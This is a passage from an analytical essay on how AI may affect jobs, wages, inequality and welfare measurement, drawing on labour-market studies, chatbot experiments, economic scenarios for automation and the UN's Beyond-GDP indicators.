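The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic could also explain the fall. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), whose payroll data the Dallas researchers used, tries to rule out such explanations. It compares young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company, where a general shortage of money would affect both groups. Young workers in the more exposed jobs still did worse. AI is therefore a plausible cause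 of at least part of the fall, though companies may have over-hired in these jobs in particular.

The data on average pay are more encouraging. Another Dallas study that Kandasamy cites found that weekly wages in highly exposed industries had risen by 16.7% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% in the whole economy. But average pay can rise simply because firms employ fewer junior workers. If a firm has 80 experienced workers who earn 100 each and 20 juniors who earn 60 each, the average is 92. If it halves the number of juniors, the average rises to about 96, although nobody has had a pay rise. This effect probably can't explain the whole difference, so some experienced workers may well have gained from AI.

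Call centres have also lost jobs. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. However, the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Companies may be moving work to cheaper countries while also automating it.

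Denmark provides some of the best evidence of small effects, because its tax and payroll records cover nearly everyone. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked these records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT came out, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2%. The chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than today's systems, so this result may be out of date. An average near zero could also hide losses among the youngest workers.

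In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement". IANS's *US* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was also making some workers more productive and creating new occupations. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he adds that AI may already be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. The evidence supports his description. AI has probably harmed some groups, but they are too small to change national employment figures much.

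### An index adjusted for inequality

In June 2026 Kandasamy, an independent researcher, proposed the Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index to make it easier to see when growth goes mostly to a few people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. For each year the index takes

(1 − Gini) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer prices

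and divides the result by its value in 2010. An index above 1 is meant to show that inequality-adjusted prosperity has improved since then.

Mean income multiplied by (1 − Gini) is the income that the poorer of two people picked at random would have on average.

Suppose GDP per person rises by 10%, from 100 to 110, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and prices stay the same. The adjusted figure goes from

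100 × 0.67 = 67

to

110 × 0.60 = 66

This is a fall of about 1.5%, so the rise in inequality more than cancels the growth. Adjusted income also falls by about 5%, from 10.2 to 9.7, for the ten people whose mean income rose by a third while nine of them became poorer.

Kandasamy calculates the index for the G7 countries. GDP per person has grown faster than the index in all seven since 2010, and the gap has widened since 2022. The United States has the largest gap.

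Most of this gap probably arises because the index adjusts for inflation twice. Real GDP is already adjusted for inflation, and Kandasamy then divides it by consumer prices. If output and inequality stayed the same and prices rose by 3% a year, the index would fall by about 3% a year, even though nobody had become poorer.

Kandasamy defends this step by pointing out that GDP and consumer prices cover different goods. This difference mattered in 2022, when imported energy became expensive. But the way to allow for it is to divide GDP in current prices once by consumer prices. Kandasamy suggests this as a check but has not done it, and expects inequality to matter more than prices.

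His own American figures suggest the opposite. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by 3%. Consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers it by about 20%. Inflation was high in most rich countries after 2021, so the gap would have widened around 2022 even without AI.

Kandasamy acknowledges that his evidence doesn't show AI to be the cause. The gap also widened in Italy and Japan, which have invested little in AI, so a cause that all seven countries share, such as inflation, fits better. His figures for 2025 are preliminary, and those for 2026 are extrapolations from the first few months. A version that adjusted for prices only once could still be useful, but it would need up-to-date data on inequality, and governments usually publish inequality data a year or more late.

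His comparison with Denmark and Sweden is more informative about policy. Both countries show that heavy use of industrial robots can coexist with low inequality. Denmark spends 2.05% of GDP on retraining and helping people find work, and Sweden 1.27%, compared with 0.10% in the United States. However, factory robots may not be a good guide to AI in offices.

### Gains that GDP misses

People may also be benefiting from AI in ways that GDP doesn't record. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that in May 2025 ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Only about 4% of users were paying for it. The national accounts record the subscriptions as household consumption but don't include the value of the free service to everyone else.

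Economists can estimate that value by asking people how much money they would need to give something up. The difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it is called consumer surplus. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson offered Americans different amounts to stop using generative AI for a month. Users wanted $98 on average. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly

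82 million × $98 × 12 ≈ $96 billion a year

or $97 billion before rounding. This was about 0.3% of American GDP in 2024. The figure is probably much higher now, since more people use AI and it can do far more.

Estimates based on how much money people would demand to give up chatbots can overstate the benefit. A job applicant may use a chatbot to write long cover letters only because all the other applicants do. She would want a lot of money to stop, because she would lose out to them. But if nobody used chatbots for this, applicants would have the same chances as before and employers would have less to read. Adding up what each applicant would demand therefore shows a gain that applicants as a group don't have.

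Companies' use of AI is harder still to trace. Coyle and Poquiz compare it with steam power. A table of what each industry bought and sold would have shown rising sales of steam engines and cotton, but not that people had moved from cottages into factories. Similarly, a newspaper may employ fewer junior reporters while its remaining editors check articles that AI has drafted. Statisticians will still count these editors as journalists, even though their work has changed. Two British surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys usually don't cover what firms use it for or how much they spend on it.

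Better quality often goes unrecorded too. Statisticians try to count an improvement in a product as extra output, but this is much easier for a car than for legal advice. They often value public services at what they cost to provide, so if AI helps a school teach better with the same staff and budget, measured output doesn't change.

Measured output can even fall when people become better off. Suppose 40 patients who each used to pay a doctor $50 to ask about a minor symptom now get equally good advice from a free chatbot. GDP falls by $2,000, at least until they spend the money on something else. The patients together keep the $2,000, and each saves an afternoon. Coyle and Poquiz note that the economists Hulten and Nakamura call this output-saving technical change. But the doctors lose $2,000 of income, so that part of the patients' gain is a transfer, and the clear gain for society is the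 time that patients and doctors save.

Breast cancer screening is an example of better results from less work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 29%, and the AI group required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so the number of lives saved is less certain. A health service that pays for fewer readings would record lower costs, and GDP would not include the value of an earlier diagnosis.

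In Arab News' *A world of abundance?*, Coyle notes that steam and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics. The same could be true of AI, so its gains may be larger than measured. But GDP also leaves out most of AI's harms, so unmeasured gains don't show that its benefits outweigh them.

### Experiments on mood and loneliness

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either a therapy chatbot or a place on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6 points among those with depression who used the chatbot and by 2.6 among those who waited. This is a large benefit, though some of it may come from simply getting attention. Staff also checked the chatbot's messages for safety, which doesn't usually happen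 with ordinary chatbots.

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI companion, talk to another person, watch videos or do nothing. Talking to the AI reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. In a separate week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. A week is too short to find out whether they would gradually stop seeing their friends.

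A longer experiment had less encouraging results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

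Although the experiment was randomised, that finding is only a correlation, because people chose how long to use the chatbot. Loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier overall. The effects of conversation topics, which the researchers did assign at random, were more mixed. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose themselves, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

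These experiments suggest that AI can comfort people in the short run and that heavy use is at least a warning sign. They can't explain the fall in American friendship, most of which happened before 2020.

### Losing skills while results improve

People can also do better with AI while learning less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised maths in three groups. One group had only their textbooks and notes, one had an ordinary chatbot, and one had a chatbot that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers. The students then took an exam without AI.

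| Group | Practice results compared with no AI | Exam results compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot with hints | 127% better | About the same |

The exam showed that students with the ordinary chatbot had learned less. The practice results alone would have made both chatbots look like a great success. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem either, because the students didn't realise they had learned less. The chatbot with hints largely avoided this harm.

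Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things learned more than those who just had it write the code.

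Experienced professionals may lose skills after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

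This study compared two periods and didn't assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. Patients may still be better off if AI is always available and finds more growths than doctors do alone. The loss matters when the AI fails, when a patient goes to a clinic without it, or when someone has to judge whether the AI is right.

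## Scenarios of a largely automated economy

AI has so far had little effect on the typical worker's pay, but it also does only a small part of the economy's work. Economists disagree about how soon that will change. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to raise American productivity by only 0.71% in ten years, because he thinks it will mostly learn tasks with a clear measure of success. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has published scenarios in which output grows by 18% a year. He assumes that AI needs only more computing power to do harder tasks.

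Economic models can't settle which forecast is right, but they can help to work out who would receive the extra output.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, models the US economy to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. It assigns no probabilities to the three scenarios. The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others, such as electricians. AI affects only cognitive work, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs can move into other occupations, but the search takes time.

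| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030, compared with no AI** | | | |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
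| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' total pay | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 32.4% is relative to the size of the economy in 2030 without AI, not to its size today. Without AI, output would grow by 2% a year and be about 7% larger in 2030 than in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, it would be about 40% larger than in mid-2026.

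Nearly all the extra output in that scenario goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher than it would have been. The average wage is 9.7% higher, which sounds much better for workers than the 0.5% rise in total pay. But the average wage covers only people who have jobs, and the share of the labour force in work falls from 96.2% to 88.1%:

1.097 × 0.881 ÷ 0.962 ≈ 1.005

Most workers would be worse off. The 30% of tasks that AI affects make up about half of all cognitive work, so cognitive occupations must account for about 60% of all tasks. Of every 100 workers in 2030, roughly 45 would still have a cognitive job, 12 would be unemployed and 43 would be doing something else. Cognitive wages would be about 5% lower than in mid-2026, even though the economy had grown by 40%. Growth and welfare would therefore diverge, provided that these workers own little capital and governments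 do not compensate them for their losses.

Falling welfare would not necessarily show up in the unemployment rate. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages take a year to close half the gap to the level at which everyone could find work. If wages adjust immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed, but their wage is 42% lower than it would have been without AI. If wages hardly adjust at all, the cognitive wage is slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of these workers are unemployed.

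Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do and used the answers as inputs to the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than without AI.

### When total pay falls

Workers' total pay is output multiplied by the labour share. If output without AI would be 100 and workers would receive 60, then with output at 132 they break even at a labour share of

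60 ÷ 132 ≈ 45%

The extreme scenario is almost exactly at this point. If the labour share fell to 42% instead, workers would receive 132 × 0.42 ≈ 55.4, nearly 8% less than without AI.

A slightly different assumption about capital can produce a fall of this kind. AI needs data centres, chips and power stations. If companies can't build them fast enough, those who already own them can charge more, much as Allen thinks the owners of scarce capital did in industrial England. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of using capital increases its supply by 3%, but nobody has measured this number. The table shows the extreme scenario with other values. The last column is GDP multiplied by the labour share.

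| Extra capital when its price rises by 1% | GDP compared with no AI | Labour share | Total pay compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% | +32.4% | 45.2% | About the same |
| 6% | +37.2% | 46.9% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | 49.1% | +17% |

The same AI could therefore cut or raise workers' total pay by a sixth, depending on how quickly companies can build.

Workers can lose even when growth is less dramatic. In another version, AI is about as capable as in the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks for them and relies on scarce capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, while total pay is about 7% lower. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84% of the GDP gain.

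Wages do not necessarily fall when the labour share does, though. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a case in which AI reduces the labour share but reduces wages only if it can replace workers more easily than existing estimates suggest. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages while reducing the labour share, but notes that inequality could rise and that wages could fall in some sectors.

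### Taxes, transfers and shared ownership

In the 42% example, workers' pay falls from 60 to 55.4, a loss of 4.6. Capital income rises from 40 to 76.6, a gain of 36.6. Transferring an eighth of this gain to workers through a tax would cover their loss.

Workers as a group would also break even if they had owned an eighth of all capital from the start, because they would then receive an eighth of the gain. But if a tenth of workers held all of that capital, the rest would still lose nearly 8% of their income.

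Transfers and share ownership can both fail as remedies. A legislature has to vote for a transfer and can later repeal it. Shares pay out without a vote, but a family that sells them during a long spell of unemployment loses its protection just when capital income is growing.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its main programmes for older people. Everyone else combined would still have much more income than without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that no country has responded to technological change with transfers on this scale. When Chinese imports damaged particular American regions, those who gained from the trade mostly didn't compensate the people who were harmed.

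### Wages when machines can do almost everything

Anthropic's scenarios end in 2030, when people still do most of the work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can.

In one model, work consists of very small tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do any task below a certain level of complexity, which rises with computing power. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. Automation therefore has two opposing effects on wages. It makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because the other tasks have become more plentiful, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Once those tasks have enough workers, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

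Korinek and Suh's model starts with 4.6 units of capital and 1 unit of labour. A unit of either does the same amount of any task that machines can do, and machines do 61% of the tasks. Output is then 2.14 and wages are 1.40, so labour receives 66% of output.

Suppose machines suddenly become able to do 82% of the tasks, with no change in the amount of capital or labour. People are no longer scarce, because the amount of work going into each task is now the same for humans and machines:

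4.6 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6

Output rises by 31% to 2.80, but wages fall by 64% to 0.50. The labour share drops to 18%, and people still do almost a fifth of the tasks.

In practice, companies would respond by building more machines, which would make workers scarce again and raise their wages. The outcome depends on whether automation advances faster than capital grows. Korinek and Suh simulate four possibilities.

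| Course of automation | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly with output | Grows about 2% a year |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 | Keeps growing |
| Full automation within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation | Eventually grows 18% a year |
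| Full automation within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Eventually grows 18% a year |

The 18% depends heavily on the assumption that, in a fully automated economy, machines produce half their own value in output every year. After subtracting 10% for wear and 4% for people's impatience to consume, and dividing by 2 because people prefer to smooth their consumption over time, growth is

(50% − 10% − 4%) ÷ 2 = 18%

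With these figures, wages collapse in the long run if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% a year. A government that wanted to protect wages could therefore slow automation to that rate. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all the output that full automation could have produced.

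Wages can collapse without living standards collapsing. The basic model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the machines, so its income rises even as its wages fall. In a version with workers of different skills, a shrinking group of highly skilled people earn ever more, while everyone else's wage falls to what a machine would earn. Most people would then need to own machines or receive support from those who do.

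In other models, wages need not collapse. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that an employer will pay a worker up to the cost of the computing needed to replace her. If replicating a nurse's work takes $40 of computing an hour, she can earn up to $40 an hour, even though a machine could do her job. Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AGI, but to stop rising with the economy. If output grows tenfold while wages stay the same, a labour share of 60% falls to 6%, and it approaches zero as output keeps growing.

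Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. He gives a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that this will happen within 100 years. New technology could raise wages for many years, but it can't do so forever, because even 1% productivity growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. Once progress slows, land and energy become the main limits on output. AI workers could then bid up the price of land until many people couldn't earn enough to buy food.

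One reply to Barnett is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at every job, it is still efficient to leave people the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Barnett agrees that people would then have something to do, but points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage.

A shortage of natural resources could affect wages sooner than Barnett's physical limits would. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though machines never take over every task. But AI that speeds up research could raise wages again. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending partly on how important natural resources are and what kind of technology people develop. That seems right, since small changes to these models reverse their results.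 The models agree much more that labour's share of income would fall, so people who live mainly on wages would at best receive a shrinking part of a growing economy.

### The argument from historical precedent

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues, without a model, that farming did harm for about 10,000 years and industry for about 100, so AI's harmful period may be shorter still, though it could be very severe. The author offers odds of two to one that, if the world has superhuman AI in 2040 and things have gone at least moderately well, people will widely agree that AI was clearly harmful for a time.

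Two cases are too few to support such odds. Even if only half of technologies this large harmed the people living through them, two in a row would be harmful a quarter of the time.

The author tries to widen the sample by asking ChatGPT for the five largest technological changes in history, which adds writing, metalworking, electricity, and computing. When asked about their near-term effects, ChatGPT mentioned no harm. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been harmful on balance, and ChatGPT gave one for all five. The author acknowledges that this was a leading question. A fairer test would choose the technologies by a fixed rule and then look for both good and bad effects. One commenter thinks electricity and telephones would do well, because they quickly helped the people they reached and did little harm to people who did not yet have them.

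The two main cases are also weaker than the essay suggests. Early European farmers were only slightly shorter than foragers on average, and the evidence of worse health varies a lot from place to place. In England, national life expectancy rose until about 1820 and then levelled off, though more young children died. The essay overstates this when it says that mortality "shot up" in the mid-19th century. England is better evidence that most people can gain little from decades of growth than that they can become worse off.

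The essay's explanation is more useful than its count of cases. It suggests that vaccines, sanitation and similar technologies helped people immediately because they met needs directly, while technologies that change production or coordination tend to help powerful people first. AI meets needs directly and also changes production and coordination, so it can immediately help a patient whose cancer a doctor finds early, while a graduate who can't get a first job may lose for years. Asking which uses of AI spread fastest therefore makes more sense than asking whether AI as a whole resembles farming or vaccines.

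### The case for optimism

Many people who build AI think the gains will be large enough for everyone. Stevenson cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who speaks of "radical abundance", and Elon Musk, who expects people to have whatever goods and services they want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could give all of humanity a higher standard of living than the richest countries have now.

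Part of their case is that AI will make goods cheap. Suppose a family used to spend its whole income of 100, half of it on things that AI makes, and its income falls to 90. If the prices of those things halve, everything the family used to buy costs 25 + 50 = 75, so it is better off despite the lower income. But if the price of everything else, such as housing and personal care, also rises by 40%, the same purchases cost 25 + 70 = 95, and the family can no longer afford them.

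AI Frontiers explains why the price of services could rise in this way. When productivity grows quickly in some industries but slowly in health care and education, people spend a growing share of their money on those two services. The problem would shrink if AI became good at them too.

Medical progress could matter more to welfare than income. A worker whose pay falls by 10% but who survives a cancer that would have killed her is probably much better off. Restrepo asks whether parents would insist on a human doctor for a sick child if an AI could provide far better treatment. If such treatment is cheap and reaches everyone, welfare could rise even while wages and the labour share fall.

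The transition could also be short. At the 15% annual growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario, average income doubles in about five years, whereas wages in industrial England lagged behind output for half a century or more. A government could use such growth to finance generous support without making the rich poorer than they are today. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* grants that AI might provide everyone with an income before it takes their jobs, though its author doesn't expect this.

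The optimists argue persuasively that the resources would exist, but they have less evidence that the resources would reach the people who need them. Fast growth makes support cheaper, but someone who loses her home in the second year of a five-year transition needs help before the economy has doubled.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose sharing the gains through a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They also want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, partly because they think extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. That belief conflicts with the evidence that well-being keeps rising with the logarithm of income. But the case for redistribution doesn't depend on their view of growth, because the same evidence implies that an extra dollar raises a poor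 person's well-being more than a rich person's.

### Workers that companies can copy

After people took up farming, population growth absorbed much of the extra food. Human births couldn't absorb the output of a fast-growing AI economy, because even at 2% a year a population takes 35 years to double, while output growing at 15% a year doubles in about five. Families in rich countries have also become smaller as incomes have risen.

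Software can multiply much faster than people. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, digital workers can replace people in any job, and companies keep copying them as long as a copy earns more than its computer and electricity cost. Competition then ties everyone's wage to the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, wages do too, and after ten years a worker earns a thirty-second of her starting wage.

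With Hanson's deliberately cautious figures, the world economy grows at 45% a year instead of 4.3%, while output per worker, counting digital workers, falls at about 35% a year. The number of digital workers must therefore grow at about 45 + 35 = 80% a year, doubling in little more than ten months. This is a very fast version of the Malthusian mechanism, with wages falling towards the cost of running a digital worker, which could be far below what a human needs to live.

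Human incomes can still rise if people keep a fixed share of the capital, because they then receive the same share of rapidly growing output. Wages can also rise if people will pay for services that only humans can provide. If such services continue to earn 5% of output, human wages grow with the economy. *What the Future Holds* describes humans living well from their land, capital and robots, while the robots earn only their subsistence. But a person who owns nothing would be closer to the position of a forager whose land farmers had taken.

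The poverty of digital workers matters in itself only if they have welfare. If they feel nothing, their "subsistence wage" is only the cost of their electricity, and nobody suffers because it is low. *What the Future Holds* compares such a machine to a toaster, which can't envy its owner. If digital workers have welfare and vastly outnumber humans, as they could, the typical member of the economy would live on almost nothing. GDP per person would not show this if statisticians counted only humans.

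Low pay would not necessarily make the lives of digital minds bad, however. They don't need food or shelter, so they might be content with very little. Their welfare could depend more on what their work felt like and how their owners treated them.

### Bargaining power and political voice

Transfers and shared ownership depend on people being able to demand them. Stevenson describes how unrest in industrial Britain led to organised labour movements and political campaigns for better wages and conditions. Employers had reason to listen, because their factories couldn't run without workers.

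Automation could remove much of this power. At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulation, output would fall to zero if everyone stopped working, because some essential tasks need people. After the sudden automation in the example above, a complete strike would still stop production unless machines could also do the remaining tasks. Once machines can do everything, a complete strike would reduce output by only 18%, from 2.80 to 2.30. In Restrepo's distant future, it would have almost no effect on output.

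Governments might also need their citizens less. Restrepo lists policing and national security among the essential work that machines eventually take over. A ruler who no longer needed people to pay taxes, run the economy or enforce orders would have less reason to keep them satisfied. O'Neill and colleagues warn that AI could concentrate power and erode democratic government, which would make the economic shock harder to manage.

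One good reply to this argument is that pensioners have considerable political influence without working, because they vote. Another is that people in today's democracies would enter the transition with the right to vote, which most English workers lacked when Parliament passed the early factory laws. But the vote protects people only while those in power respect election results, and the owners of very productive AI would have a lot of money to spend on politics.

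Bargaining power would also fall unevenly. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations is a third higher than without AI, so electricians and builders could demand more even as office workers lost bargaining power. A society can also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh discuss priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, mainly because such jobs could support wages. Keeping judges and lawmakers human could also help citizens retain control of the state.

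These replies are most convincing while automation is incomplete. People would find it easier to win a lasting share of capital income while employers and governments still need them.

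## Indicators that could reveal a fall in welfare

If growth were leaving workers worse off, they would have to find out early to win a share of AI's gains while they still have bargaining power, and GDP figures might not show the harm. The most prominent proposal for better measures comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 14 experts whom the UN Secretary-General appointed in May 2025. Their report, released a year later, recommends that governments publish 31 indicators alongside GDP.

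### The UN's 31 indicators

The group sorts its indicators into four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, poverty, the richest 1%'s share of wealth |
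| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Years of life lost to early death, trust in other people, natural assets |

The last component covers what future welfare depends on, such as machines, skills, institutions and nature. Many countries already collect nearly half of the 31 indicators, because these come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015.

The list could miss some divergences. Its income measure, household disposable income per person, is a mean, so it could rise while most people became poorer. The Gini coefficient, also on the list, would show that inequality had risen but not that the typical person had lost money. The list's coverage of time use is limited to unpaid housework and care, so it would have missed the longer working hours of industrial England.

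The group expects AI to affect every area of its framework, and thinks the effects could be as far-reaching as those of the printing press or the internet. It warns of mass unemployment but also sees the promise of faster productivity growth. But only one of its 31 indicators, the share of young people and adults with computing skills, is about digital technology. The group acknowledges that this indicator doesn't fully capture who gains from the technology and who bears the risks. It wants a permanent body of statisticians to revise the list as technology changes.

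### How late the figures arrive

Governments publish GDP every quarter, but several of the UN indicators have an average lag of two to four years. In early 2026, the latest international figures were from 2021 for healthy life expectancy and from 2020 for low birthweight, both before ChatGPT's release. In *A New Framework for Measuring Progress*, Mahler (2026) reports that the latest poverty survey is more than five years old in 60% of low- and middle-income economies.

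Such lags would have mattered little in industrial England, where real wages stagnated for 30 years, but they matter much more if AI changes the economy quickly. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% in less than four years, before an indicator with a four-year lag would show any of the rise.

Part of the delay comes from collecting comparable figures worldwide. Individual governments often have the data much earlier, since hospitals weigh babies at birth and officials register deaths within days or weeks. Publishing these records sooner would be cheaper than inventing new indicators.

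### Ten indicators compared

Seven of the indicators in this table are on the UN list, which leaves out median disposable income and child growth and covers only part of time use. The times in the table apply only if a government collects the data regularly.

| Indicator | What a change for the worse would mean | How soon it would show | How it can mislead | How to look for AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
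| Median disposable income | The typical household has less to spend | A year or more | Omits health, free time and the fate of the poorest | Compare households by occupation |
| Labour underutilisation | More people want work or longer hours | Months | Stays low if people accept much lower pay | Compare exposed and other jobs in the same firm |
| Healthy life expectancy | Lives are shorter or include more illness | Years | Earlier diagnosis can make people look sicker | Compare places that adopted AI at different times |
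| Years of life lost | More people die young | Months | An epidemic or a new drug can hide other trends | Compare causes of death by last occupation |
| Low birthweight | More mothers are ill, underfed or under strain | Under a year | Better care can turn stillbirths into small live babies | Compare parents in exposed and other jobs |
| Child growth | More children are hungry or often ill | One to several years | Changes little where food is plentiful | Compare regions that lost work to AI with similar ones |
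| Time use | People have less free time or company | A year | Unwanted free time looks like leisure | Collect diaries before and after a workplace adopts AI |
| Life satisfaction | People rate their lives lower | A year | People's standards change | Follow the same people as AI changes their work |
| Loneliness | More people feel alone | A year | A chatbot can ease the feeling while friendships lapse | Give some people access to AI companions at random |
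| Trust in others | More people expect to be cheated | A year, but current surveys take longer | Distrust is sensible if fraud has increased | Compare people who meet more and less AI-generated fraud |

Median disposable income is the best single test of whether gains are going to a few people. It is measured after taxes and benefits, so it wouldn't wrongly show a loss if wages fell but the government made up the difference. Like GDP per person, it would also show whether population growth was absorbing the gains.

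But median household income can rise because poorer households drop out of the count. Suppose five households have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the median is 30. The two poorest households are young people living alone. They lose their jobs and move in with their parents, who are the two richest households. The three remaining households have incomes of 30, 40 and 50, so the median rises to 40. Statisticians can avoid most of this error by counting people instead of households and adjusting for household size.

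Labour underutilisation is broader than unemployment. It also counts part-time workers who want more hours and people who want a job but aren't looking or couldn't start right away. Suppose that in a labour force of 100 people, 4 are unemployed and 5 want longer hours, and another 3 people outside the labour force want work. Unemployment is 4%, but underutilisation is

(4 + 5 + 3) ÷ (100 + 3) ≈ 11.7%

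This indicator would reveal many graduates who have given up looking for a first job, but not those who have settled for full-time work in a café. It would also miss a sharp fall in pay. In the version of Anthropic's extreme scenario where wages adjust at once, nearly all cognitive workers have jobs, but they earn 42% less than they would have without AI.

Years of life lost is the most useful health indicator for finding sudden harm to working-age people. Each death before 75 counts as the number of years remaining until that age, so one death at 25 counts as much as ten deaths at 70. A rise in suicides or overdoses among people who had lost their careers would raise this figure far more than it would raise total deaths. Healthy life expectancy also covers illness, but it changes slowly. It could even fall as medicine improved, because more people would report being ill if AI found diseases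 earlier.

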